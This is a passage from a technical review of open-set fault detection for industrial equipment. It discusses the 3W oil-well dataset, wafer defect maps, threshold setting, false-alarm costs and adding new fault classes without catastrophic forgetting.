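Mixing the three origins creates a larger problem. The simulated signals contain no noise, and they all come from one model of one well, which represents a hydrate as a valve closing at a constant rate. If researchers pooled all the data and held out rapid loss of productivity as the unknown fault, 98% of the unknown instances would be simulated, while every instance of fully normal operation is real. A score that only separated simulated signals from real ones would therefore appear to detect the unknown fault very well. Simulated events can help with training, but a test of readiness for service should use only real ones. The hand-drawn events are even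 less suitable as unknowns, because they cover only well-known signatures.

Version 2.0.0 also labels the well's operating status, such as open, shut in or restarting. These labels help to distinguish a new fault from a new operating condition, because a recording of normal operation can include a shutdown and a release of pressure, which may look far more unusual than a slowly developing fault.

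### Results on real wells

Detectors that train only on normal data treat every fault as unseen, so their results show how well the faults can be distinguished from normal data. In *Anomaly detection in oil-producing wells*, Fernandes Jr., Komati and Gazolli (2023) compared several such detectors on the first version of 3W and reported real and simulated instances separately. The best was the local outlier factor, which compares how densely the training data surround a point with how densely they surround its neighbours. Its highest F1 score was 87.0% on real instances and 92.0% on simulated ones. A detector would score 87% if, for example, it missed 13% of the faulty data and 13% of its alarms were false.

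Fernandes Jr. and colleagues suggest that this method did best because normal operation forms several clusters instead of one. Li and colleagues found the same structure in the faults of a simulated plant with several operating modes. However, Fernandes Jr. and colleagues gave each instance its own classifier and settings, so the 87% doesn't measure how well a single detector would work on an unfamiliar well.

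Other published figures do not account for false alarms. *Detection of Unexpected Events in Oil Wells Using Deep Learning* (2024) cites an earlier comparison of one-class detectors with recall above 0.98. Recall is the share of faults detected, so a detector that raised an alarm for every window would have a recall of 1.

In *Classification of undesirable events in oil well operation*, Turan and Jäschke trained a closed-set classifier to identify normal operation and seven event types from version 1. They excluded mineral scale because it had only four instances at the time. They also removed two sensors that the simulator lacked, because a classifier could have used the missing readings to tell simulated wells from real ones. Their decision tree reached an average F1 score of 0.85 on event instances held out of training.

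The test mixed real and simulated events, although the abstract presents this as success on real ones. Excluding flow instability, 92% of the fault instances available to Turan and Jäschke were simulated. The lowest F1 score, 0.49, was for the safety valve closing unprompted. This fault had the fewest instances, and most of them were real, so either scarcity or the difficulty of real signals could explain the score. The flow instability instances were all real and the F1 score was 0.95, which shows that real events can be classified well when there are hundreds of examples.

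The split could also cause leakage, because Turan and Jäschke kept all windows of an event together but did not prevent different events from the same well from appearing in both training and testing. petrodb's *Petrobras 3W Dataset*, a republication of the data, recommends splitting by well because recordings from one well share operating conditions. Simulated instances have the same problem when they appear in both training and testing, since they all come from one modelled well, although the republication treats them as exempt.

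Some researchers have moved on to open-world learning, in which a system first rejects unfamiliar events and then learns them as new classes. Two of the 146 works in the 3W Dataset's *Lists of Citations* have open-world learning in their titles, a journal article and a doctoral thesis, both by Lucas Lopes in 2025. *An Explainable LLM Agent Layer for Open-World Anomaly Detection in Oil Wells* (Lopes, Vieira and colleagues, 2026) adds an agent based on a large language model, together with computed metrics and a profile of each class. For an operator, the most informative test of such systems would leave whole wells out of training and report, for real events alone, the share of held-out events rejected and the share of known events named correctly.

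### A comparison from chip production

*Deep Open-Set Recognition for Silicon Wafer Production Monitoring* (Frittoli, Carrera and colleagues, 2021) tests open-set recognition on production data from an STMicroelectronics plant in Italy, but the inputs are defect maps, not time series. Each map lists the positions of the defects that an inspection machine found on a silicon wafer. A few scattered defects are normal, while a ring or a scratch can point to a particular fault in the production line. A new pattern may come from a problem engineers have not seen before.

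Their network reads each map at its full resolution of 20,000 by 20,000 positions and condenses it into a vector z of 128 features. Most earlier methods first shrink the map to a small image, which may remove details that would reveal a new pattern. The rejection score comes from a mixture of Gaussian distributions fitted to the features of the known classes:

s(z) = −log Σ_j π_j N(z; μ_j, Σ_j)

Here π_j is the weight of component j, and N is a Gaussian density with mean μ_j and covariance Σ_j. A map far from every component gets a high score. Class imbalance can affect the score through the weights. The plant's data contain 20,309 normal maps but 71 of the rarest pattern. If each class had one component of the same shape, weighted by these counts, a typical map of the rarest pattern would score higher than a typical normal map by log(20,309/71), or about 5.7. Frittoli and colleagues create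 altered copies of the maps to reduce the effect of imbalance during training.

The researchers report that their method detected new patterns significantly better than other open-set methods. They applied those methods to the same network, so the advantage doesn't come from a better classifier. However, the "new" patterns were known classes held out one at a time, because even with nearly 32,000 labelled maps, the researchers had no ready supply of labelled examples of new patterns.

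In other respects, wafers are easier to study than wells. The rarest wafer pattern has 71 examples, while the rarest real event in 3W has four. A defect map is complete once the inspection ends, whereas a fault in a time series develops gradually. Frittoli and colleagues could also show that their alterations never turn a new pattern into a known one, while stretching a vibration signal can make one bearing fault look like another.

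### Uncertain labels and uncertain onsets

When equipment fails in service, someone has to identify the fault afterwards, often from repair records. Suppose cavitation, a fault absent from the training data, shakes a water pump until a bearing wears out, and the crew replaces the bearing and logs "bearing fault". If a monitor had reported "unknown" during the early cavitation, a researcher relying on the log would count that correct rejection as a false one. The researcher would also score a closed-set classifier as correct throughout if it had always output "bearing fault".

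The 3W labels went through a more careful process. Experts from Petrobras and its partners labelled the real recordings, a committee reviewed the labels and a curator approved them. But the process covers only events with archived records. Vargas and colleagues also didn't verify the original units or whether each variable name was linked to the right sensor. If the system listed a pressure of 200 bar as 200 psi, the conversion to standard units would make it about 14 times too low. A rejection score might well flag such a recording because of this clerical error rather than a fault.

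The start of a fault is often uncertain too. Turan and Jäschke plot one hydrate event with a labelled onset of 01:01, but the first changes are too small to see. They suggest that a plug may have formed between 03:00 and 05:00, and the well settled into its faulty state at about 06:21. A monitor that rejected every window from 03:00 would catch 63% of the period from the labelled onset to 06:21. If the expert had placed the onset at 03:00, the same monitor would catch 100%, and its detection delay would drop from two hours to zero.

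Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by leaving out the hours around the onset, but a warning would be most useful in those hours. Reporting the delay for each event and the evidence for its onset would be more informative than a single score over all windows.

### Held-out faults and unforeseen ones

In a held-out-class test, the fault treated as unknown is one that engineers have already identified and labelled in the recordings. This favours faults with a clear effect on the existing sensors. If a fault affects none of the 27 variables in 3W, experts can't find it in the recordings, so it will never serve as a test class. Held-out faults may therefore be easier to detect than unforeseen ones.

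A held-out fault can also be closely related to a known one. For example, flow instability in a well can escalate into severe slugging. If flow instability is a known class and slugging is not, labeling slugging as flow instability counts as an error but still gives the operator a useful warning, as with the ball faults of different sizes in the bearing tests. An unforeseen fault might be unrelated to any known fault, which could make it easier to notice, or it might look exactly like normal operation.

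As in the Tennessee Eastman tests, results depend on which classes researchers hold out. *Unsupervised detection and open-set classification of fast-ramped flexibility activation events* (2021), a study of events on electricity grids, tested an open-set classifier with two known classes and up to three unknown ones. Adding the second unknown class did not affect performance, but adding the third lowered it. With all three, the classifier rejected 71% of the unknown observations. Researchers cannot calculate this rate for faults that have not happened yet, because they cannot sample from faults that engineers have not anticipated.

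A fault may also be new to the classifier, to the plant or to the industry, and a held-out class is new only to the classifier. The creators of 3W hope that other oil companies will contribute recordings, so that events rare for one operator become less rare in the shared data. Many faults that are new to a plant would then be known classes. The remaining unknowns would be faults that no contributor had recorded, and held-out-class tests provide the least evidence about these.

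The history of 3W offers a somewhat more realistic test. Hydrate in the service line was not an event type in version 1. Using the seven variables that both versions share, researchers could train a classifier and set its threshold on version 1 data alone, then test it on the 57 real recordings of the new type. Engineers already knew about hydrates in 2019, so the fault would not be unforeseen, but the people who chose the original classes and sensors did not have this test in mind.

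A trial on working equipment would be stronger evidence. The system would have to log each rejection before anyone opened the machine, and an inspection would then need to find a fault that was absent from the training data. Engineers would also need to inspect some machines that the system had accepted, because unknown faults it missed might otherwise never be found.

Such a trial would need many machines or many years. The 3W dataset gives a sense of scale, although it is not a complete log of faults. It contains 182 real events other than flow instability, from 42 wells over 12 years. If 5% of those events had been new when they occurred, the wells would have had about nine new faults in that time.

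## Setting the threshold and acting on a rejection

A monitor on a working pump applies a single threshold to a stream of windows that are nearly all healthy, so a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable alarm. Suppose the scores of known and unknown windows follow two normal distributions of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.99. A threshold that rejects 5% of known windows then catches 95% of unknown ones. If operators can tolerate only one false rejection in 10,000 known windows, the threshold has to be stricter and catches only 33% of unknown ones.

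### Choosing a threshold without unknown faults

Engineers usually set the threshold using the scores of known windows. Song and colleagues used the training windows, which is risky because the network has already been fitted to them. New windows of the same class tend to score as less familiar, so the true rate of false rejections can exceed the intended 5%.

*MouldIt* (2026), a study of injection moulding, uses separate validation cycles and gives each known class its own limit. Its score is

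N(x) = max(min_q M_q(x)/η_q, R(x)/η_R)

where M_q is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class q, R is the reconstruction error, and each η is the 95th percentile of that quantity on the validation cycles. A cycle 12 units from a class with a limit of 10, and 30 units from a class with a limit of 40, has ratios of 1.2 and 0.75, so the second class accepts it. If a plant rejects every cycle with a score above 1, each of the two terms can reject up to 5% of the known validation cycles, and together they can reject up to 10%.

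A percentile also needs enough data. With 25 held-out windows of a fault, the 95th percentile depends on the one or two highest scores. *Adaptive Unknown Fault Detection and Few-Shot Continual Learning for Condition Monitoring*, the ultrasonic welding study, had about that many samples per class and instead set limits at three standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, one such limit rejects 0.27% of known samples, but the method checks several directions in the feature space, and ten independent checks would reject 2.7%. Real scores often have longer tails, so the actual rate could be higher.

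Some papers avoid the problem by tuning the threshold on the unknown classes. Zhao and colleagues did this for each dataset and arrived at thresholds of 13.0, 4.5 and 9.9, so a threshold from one dataset would have been a poor choice for another. Tuning this way can make results look better than they are. For example, if known scores average 0 and an unknown fault's scores average 4, both with a standard deviation of 1, a researcher with samples of that fault can set the threshold at 2 and report an error rate of 2.3% on both known and unknown windows. If the next fault's scores average 2, the same threshold misses half of its windows.

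In a harder test, *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2026) kept the classifier and its reporting rule fixed and applied three kinds of sensor fault outside the system's five categories: offsets that grew with engine load, stuck readings, and offsets in two sensors at once. All 3,150 groups of readings in each test raised an alarm, but the system gave a familiar diagnosis to 98.5%, 90.2% and 98.2% of them, respectively. Withholding uncertain diagnoses did not reliably separate out the unfamiliar faults.

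### False rejections by the hour

An hour of data contains about 85,700 windows of 0.042 seconds placed end to end. At a 5% false-rejection rate, one healthy machine produces about 4,300 false rejections an hour.

The share of rejections that are real depends on how common unknown faults are. If π is the share of windows with an unknown fault, d the detection rate and f the false-rejection rate, then

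share of rejections that are real = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

A pump that spends one hour in 10,000 with an unknown fault has a π of 0.0001. With a detection rate d of 95% and a false-rejection rate f of 5%, only about one rejection in 530 comes from an unknown fault. For half of the rejections to come from unknown faults, f would have to fall to about one in 10,500, which would still mean eight false rejections an hour.

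Inspecting finished products is easier, because each product needs only one decision. At the 0.6% fault rate that Wheat and colleagues list for a Bosch production line, about 10% of rejections would be real faults with the same d and f. *A Data-Driven Framework for Unsupervised Monitoring of Transmission Systems* (2026) describes a case study at Ford that monitored transmissions in their final factory test. On one dataset, the method flagged 0.56% of units, including all three that had a warranty claim or an earlier anomaly code. At that rate, inspectors would have to examine 56 of every 10,000 transmissions.

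### Waiting for several rejections

A monitor can wait to raise an alarm until it has rejected several windows in a row. *Reconstruction-Based Diagnosis through Gödel-Regularized Virtual Observability* (2026) confirms a symptom only after a set number of consecutive threshold crossings, but records the first crossing as the onset, so the wait delays the alarm without shifting the estimate of when the fault began.

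This would work extremely well if healthy windows were independent, but neighbouring windows share the same load, temperature and background noise, so one false rejection makes the next more likely. The table compares independent windows with a case in which 80% of false rejections are followed by another. Both cases have a 5% false-rejection rate, and each run of rejections raises at most one alarm.

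| Rejections in a row before an alarm | False alarms, independent windows | False alarms, similar neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 an hour | 549 an hour |
| 5 | One every 39 hours | 351 an hour |
| 48 | Practically never | One every 42 hours |

Waiting for 48 windows takes only two seconds. The bigger drawback is that the rule can miss intermittent or faint faults. If a fault causes half of the windows to be rejected, independently of each other, a run of five rejections takes 2.6 seconds on average to occur, but a run of 48 would take longer than the lifetime of any pump.

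Counting rejections over a period avoids this. For example, a rule could raise an alarm when more than 429 of the last minute's 1,429 windows (30%) were rejected. A healthy pump averages 71 rejections a minute, with a standard deviation of about 24 even after allowing for the similarity between neighbouring windows, so the limit is far above its normal variation. The fault that causes half of the windows to be rejected would pass the limit after about 33 seconds.

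A half-minute delay doesn't matter for a bearing that wears out over weeks, but it might for a pump that has lost its inlet flow. *OperAItor* (2026) injected faults into a chemical process, and its monitor confirmed a tripped pump within 2.0 minutes, a loss of condenser cooling within 1.5 and a biased pressure sensor within 1.0.

A short waiting period does not remove false alarms from slow disturbances, because an unusual load that lasts ten minutes can produce about 14,300 rejections in a row. For a pump with one unknown fault every 10,000 hours, one false alarm every 42 hours means about 240 false alarms per real fault. Rare, slow disturbances are also hard to measure in advance. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms are no more common than faults, engineers would need about 30,000 hours of healthy operation without an alarm, or nearly three and a half years.

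### What each error costs

The right threshold depends on what the errors cost. Let I be the cost of an inspection, F the further cost if it proves needless, such as lost production, and M the cost of a missed unknown. If q is the probability that the fault is unknown, rejecting costs I + (1 − q)F on average and accepting costs qM. (Here the alternative to an unknown fault is a healthy pump, and the repair itself costs the same either way.) Rejecting is cheaper when

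q > (I + F) / (M + F)

To turn this into a threshold on the score s, let g(s) and h(s) be the densities of the score for unknown faults and for healthy operation. By Bayes' rule, the plant should reject when

g(s)/h(s) > [(1 − π)/π] × (I + F)/(M − I)

Consider two machines with one decision a day, a 1-in-1,000 chance of an unknown fault each day, an inspection cost of $500 and a further $1,500 for a needless one. On the first, a missed fault endangers people and costs $2 million. The second is a cheap pump with a spare beside it, and a missed fault costs $4,000. Healthy scores average 0 and unknown ones 3, both with a standard deviation of 1:

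| | Safety-critical machine | Cheap pump |
|---|---|---|
| Reject if the probability of an unknown fault exceeds | 0.1% | 36% |
| Score threshold | 1.50 | 3.62 |
| False rejections | One every 15 days | One every 18 years |
| Unknown faults missed | 6.7% | 73% |
| Average daily cost without a monitor | $2,000 | $4.00 |
| Average daily cost with a monitor | $268 | $3.36 |

For the cheap pump, the best possible threshold misses most unknown faults and saves 64 cents a day, which probably wouldn't pay for the sensors.

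A real plant can't calculate these thresholds, because it doesn't know g(s) for a fault it has never seen. It can still calculate an upper limit on false rejections. Even a perfect detector saves only π(M − I) per decision, so monitoring loses money if

f > π(M − I) / [(1 − π)(I + F)]

The limit on the false-rejection rate for the cheap pump is 0.18%. The customary 5% would cost $100 a day in needless inspections to save at most $3.50, however good the rejection score is. The formula sets no practical limit for the safety-critical machine, but the maintenance team only has time for so many inspections.

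Song and colleagues consider needless inspections safer than missed unknowns, particularly for new or safety-critical machines. That reasoning is sound for the first machine, but the extra inspections would be expensive for the second. Wheat and colleagues make a similar distinction between missing dangerous bacteria in food and missing a bubble in paint. They add that false alarms can matter more than misses when each false alarm wastes a good product and a later inspection would catch the missed defects.

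### False alerts and trust

The cost F also includes the risk that crews stop acting on alarms, which is harder to quantify. Airlines have had this problem with predictive maintenance, which uses sensor data to replace parts before they fail. Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* (2026) describes maintenance companies as adapting their strategies to balance accuracy and risk.

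The aviation industry already considers this trade-off. In a presentation, Boeing (2019) weighed the cost of "no fault found" results, in which a workshop finds nothing wrong with a part, against the cost of unscheduled maintenance that an alert could have avoided. Boeing also called the ability to act on an alert "key". In Air International (2023), Miret Mora warned that predictive maintenance could lead to unnecessary work on aircraft and more "no fault found" results. These accounts show that the industry takes false alerts seriously, but they don't measure how quickly trust falls as false alerts accumulate.

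A workshop report of "no fault found" is weak evidence that a rejection was false. As Miret Mora explains, the workshop may have received the part too early to detect the failure. This is a particular risk with an unknown fault, because the technicians don't know what to look for.

The verdict matters even more if it changes the monitor. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) lets a quality engineer mark a flagged product image as "normal" or "defect", which immediately changes the stored examples without retraining. In one demonstration, a short review session removed a false alarm on images outside the session, while real defects were still flagged. On a pump, the same procedure could make the monitor permanently accept early cavitation after one mistaken "no fault found". It would be safer to store windows marked "no fault found" separately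 until the machine has run for some time without trouble.

Following up on repairs would also help. In an undated statement to customers, Boeing describes checking whether an action taken on an alert resolved the problem. If scores return to normal after a repair prompted by a rejected window, that is good evidence that the crew found the cause, provided the operating condition is the same as before.

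### From rejected windows to a named fault

The label "unknown" gives a crew little information, so the monitor should also report which measurements were unusual. In *OperAItor*, the measurements that contributed most to an alarm matched the affected equipment. When a reflux pump failed, for instance, they included the liquid level of the drum it draws from and a temperature controller. This can narrow the search for the cause, but the crew still needs to confirm it physically. *LaplaceDiag* (2026), which traces faults to individual pumps, cautions that an alarm does not establish a pump fault, because a leak or a sensor offset can also trigger it.

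One fault can produce thousands of rejected windows, so engineers need to group them before anyone labels them. *Online Open-World Wafer Defect Discovery using Hyperdimensional Computing* (2026) does this during chip production. It merges wafers with similar unknown patterns into a stored group and treats recurrence as a sign of a continuing production problem. Recurrence is harder to interpret for a pump, because a new operating speed also produces similar rejections day after day.

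The welding study follows a rejection through all the remaining steps. Its 270 samples cover three tool conditions and three surface conditions. The six classes with a new or worn tool were known, and the three with a damaged tool were unknown. To group samples, the method calculates the average cosine similarity between a sample's features and those of each known class:

s_i(x) = (1/n_i) Σ_{x′ in class i} z(x)·z(x′) / (‖z(x)‖ ‖z(x′)‖)

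Each sample becomes a list of six similarities, and a clustering algorithm groups samples with similar lists. It found five clusters with a purity of 72%, meaning 72% of samples belonged to the most common class in their cluster.

That is good enough to decide what to inspect first, but not to assign labels automatically. If an engineer gave five random samples the majority label of their cluster, all five labels would be correct only about 19% of the time. Clustering on similarities can also group different faults together. Cavitation and a loose mounting bolt, for example, might have the same low similarities to healthy operation, a bearing fault and misalignment, and would then be grouped together even if their features differed.

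Some groups of unfamiliar samples should not become new classes. *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* recommends first deciding whether an unfamiliar sample is noise or a valid measurement, which may require further sampling and an expert's judgement. It adds a new class only after more samples of the same kind have accumulated.

### Adding a class without losing the old ones

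The simplest update is to train the existing network on the new fault. This usually causes catastrophic forgetting, in which the network loses its ability to recognise earlier classes. *TypiCore* (2026) groups the remedies into three families: penalising changes to the network, giving new classes their own parts of it, and replaying stored examples of old classes.

The welding study kept the first two hidden layers fixed and retrained only the third layer and an enlarged output layer. Retrained on about 25 samples of each known class and five of one new class, the network was 98% accurate on unseen samples, and all its errors were among the old classes. Accuracy fell and varied more when the researchers added three classes at once with very few samples of each. This update works only if the fixed layers already separate the new fault from the old classes.

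Other methods leave the old classes unchanged. *Continual Event Recognition for Autonomous Optical Network Monitoring* (2026) monitors optical fibres by comparing signals with a prototype for each class. It rejected about 99.8% of samples from a new disturbance, a fan shaking a cable, and then built a new prototype from a few of them. *TRACE* (2026) trains a separate generative model for each class of time series on top of fixed features, so it needs no stored data from old classes. Either method can still assign windows from an old class to a new one if the two classes lie close together.

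Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Class Incremental Fault Diagnosis under Limited Fault Data*, measured forgetting over five rounds of training. Each round added two classes on Tennessee Eastman, for a total of ten, and one on the Cranfield flow facility, for a total of five. Fault data were scarce. The Tennessee Eastman experiment below used 48 training samples per fault and 500 healthy samples, and the flow facility experiment used five to ten per fault and 200 healthy samples.

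Their method stores a small set of old examples and trains on them together with the new data. It adds two losses, the supervised contrastive loss and a distillation loss that keeps the new network close to the previous one:

L = L_contrastive − (1/2N) Σ_i Σ_a P_old(i, a) log P_new(i, a)

P(i, a) is a softmax over the similarities between sample i and the other samples in a batch of 2N, so the second term penalises changes in which samples the network represents as similar. A random forest trained on balanced samples then assigns the classes. The table gives the accuracy over all classes learned so far. Fine-tuning has no protection against forgetting, and iCaRL is an older method that also stores examples.

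| Data and method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee Eastman, fine-tuning | 99.4% | 47.0% | 32.0% | 15.9% | 17.6% |
| Tennessee Eastman, iCaRL | 98.7% | 72.4% | 60.7% | 58.3% | 54.0% |
| Tennessee Eastman, Zhang and colleagues | 98.9% | 98.5% | 98.3% | 83.2% | 72.3% |
| Flow facility, fine-tuning | 100% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 25.0% | 20.0% |
| Flow facility, iCaRL | 100% | 94.2% | 92.5% | 97.7% | 93.2% |
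| Flow facility, Zhang and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |

On the flow facility, fine-tuning scored exactly one half, one third, one quarter and one fifth. A classifier would get these scores by giving every test window the same label, presumably that of the newest class. Zhang and colleagues' method avoided this, but on Tennessee Eastman it lost 26 points between the third and fifth rounds. Some of that loss may come from harder faults in the later rounds rather than from forgetting.

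In the same Tennessee Eastman experiment, the choice of stored examples had a large effect on final accuracy, which was 44% with randomly chosen examples, 68% with examples near the centre of each class and 72% with examples near its edge. In a plant, mislabelled windows are also likely to lie near the edge, so engineers should check the stored examples by hand. All the new faults in this study had correct labels, so these accuracies exclude the errors that rejection and grouping would introduce.

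Zhang and colleagues recommend retraining the model offline at intervals and then installing the updated version, because learning new faults fully online is difficult. Many plants could also keep every fault recording, since fault data are scarce and take up little storage. Retraining on all the recordings would avoid most forgetting but would take more computation.

Every update that changes the features also changes the rejection scores, so engineers have to set the threshold again. The threshold is least reliable for the new class, which has few windows. If the new class is cavitation, and engineers hold out five windows and set the class's threshold at the highest score among them, the monitor will on average reject one in six further cavitation windows as unknown, even if all the windows are independent.
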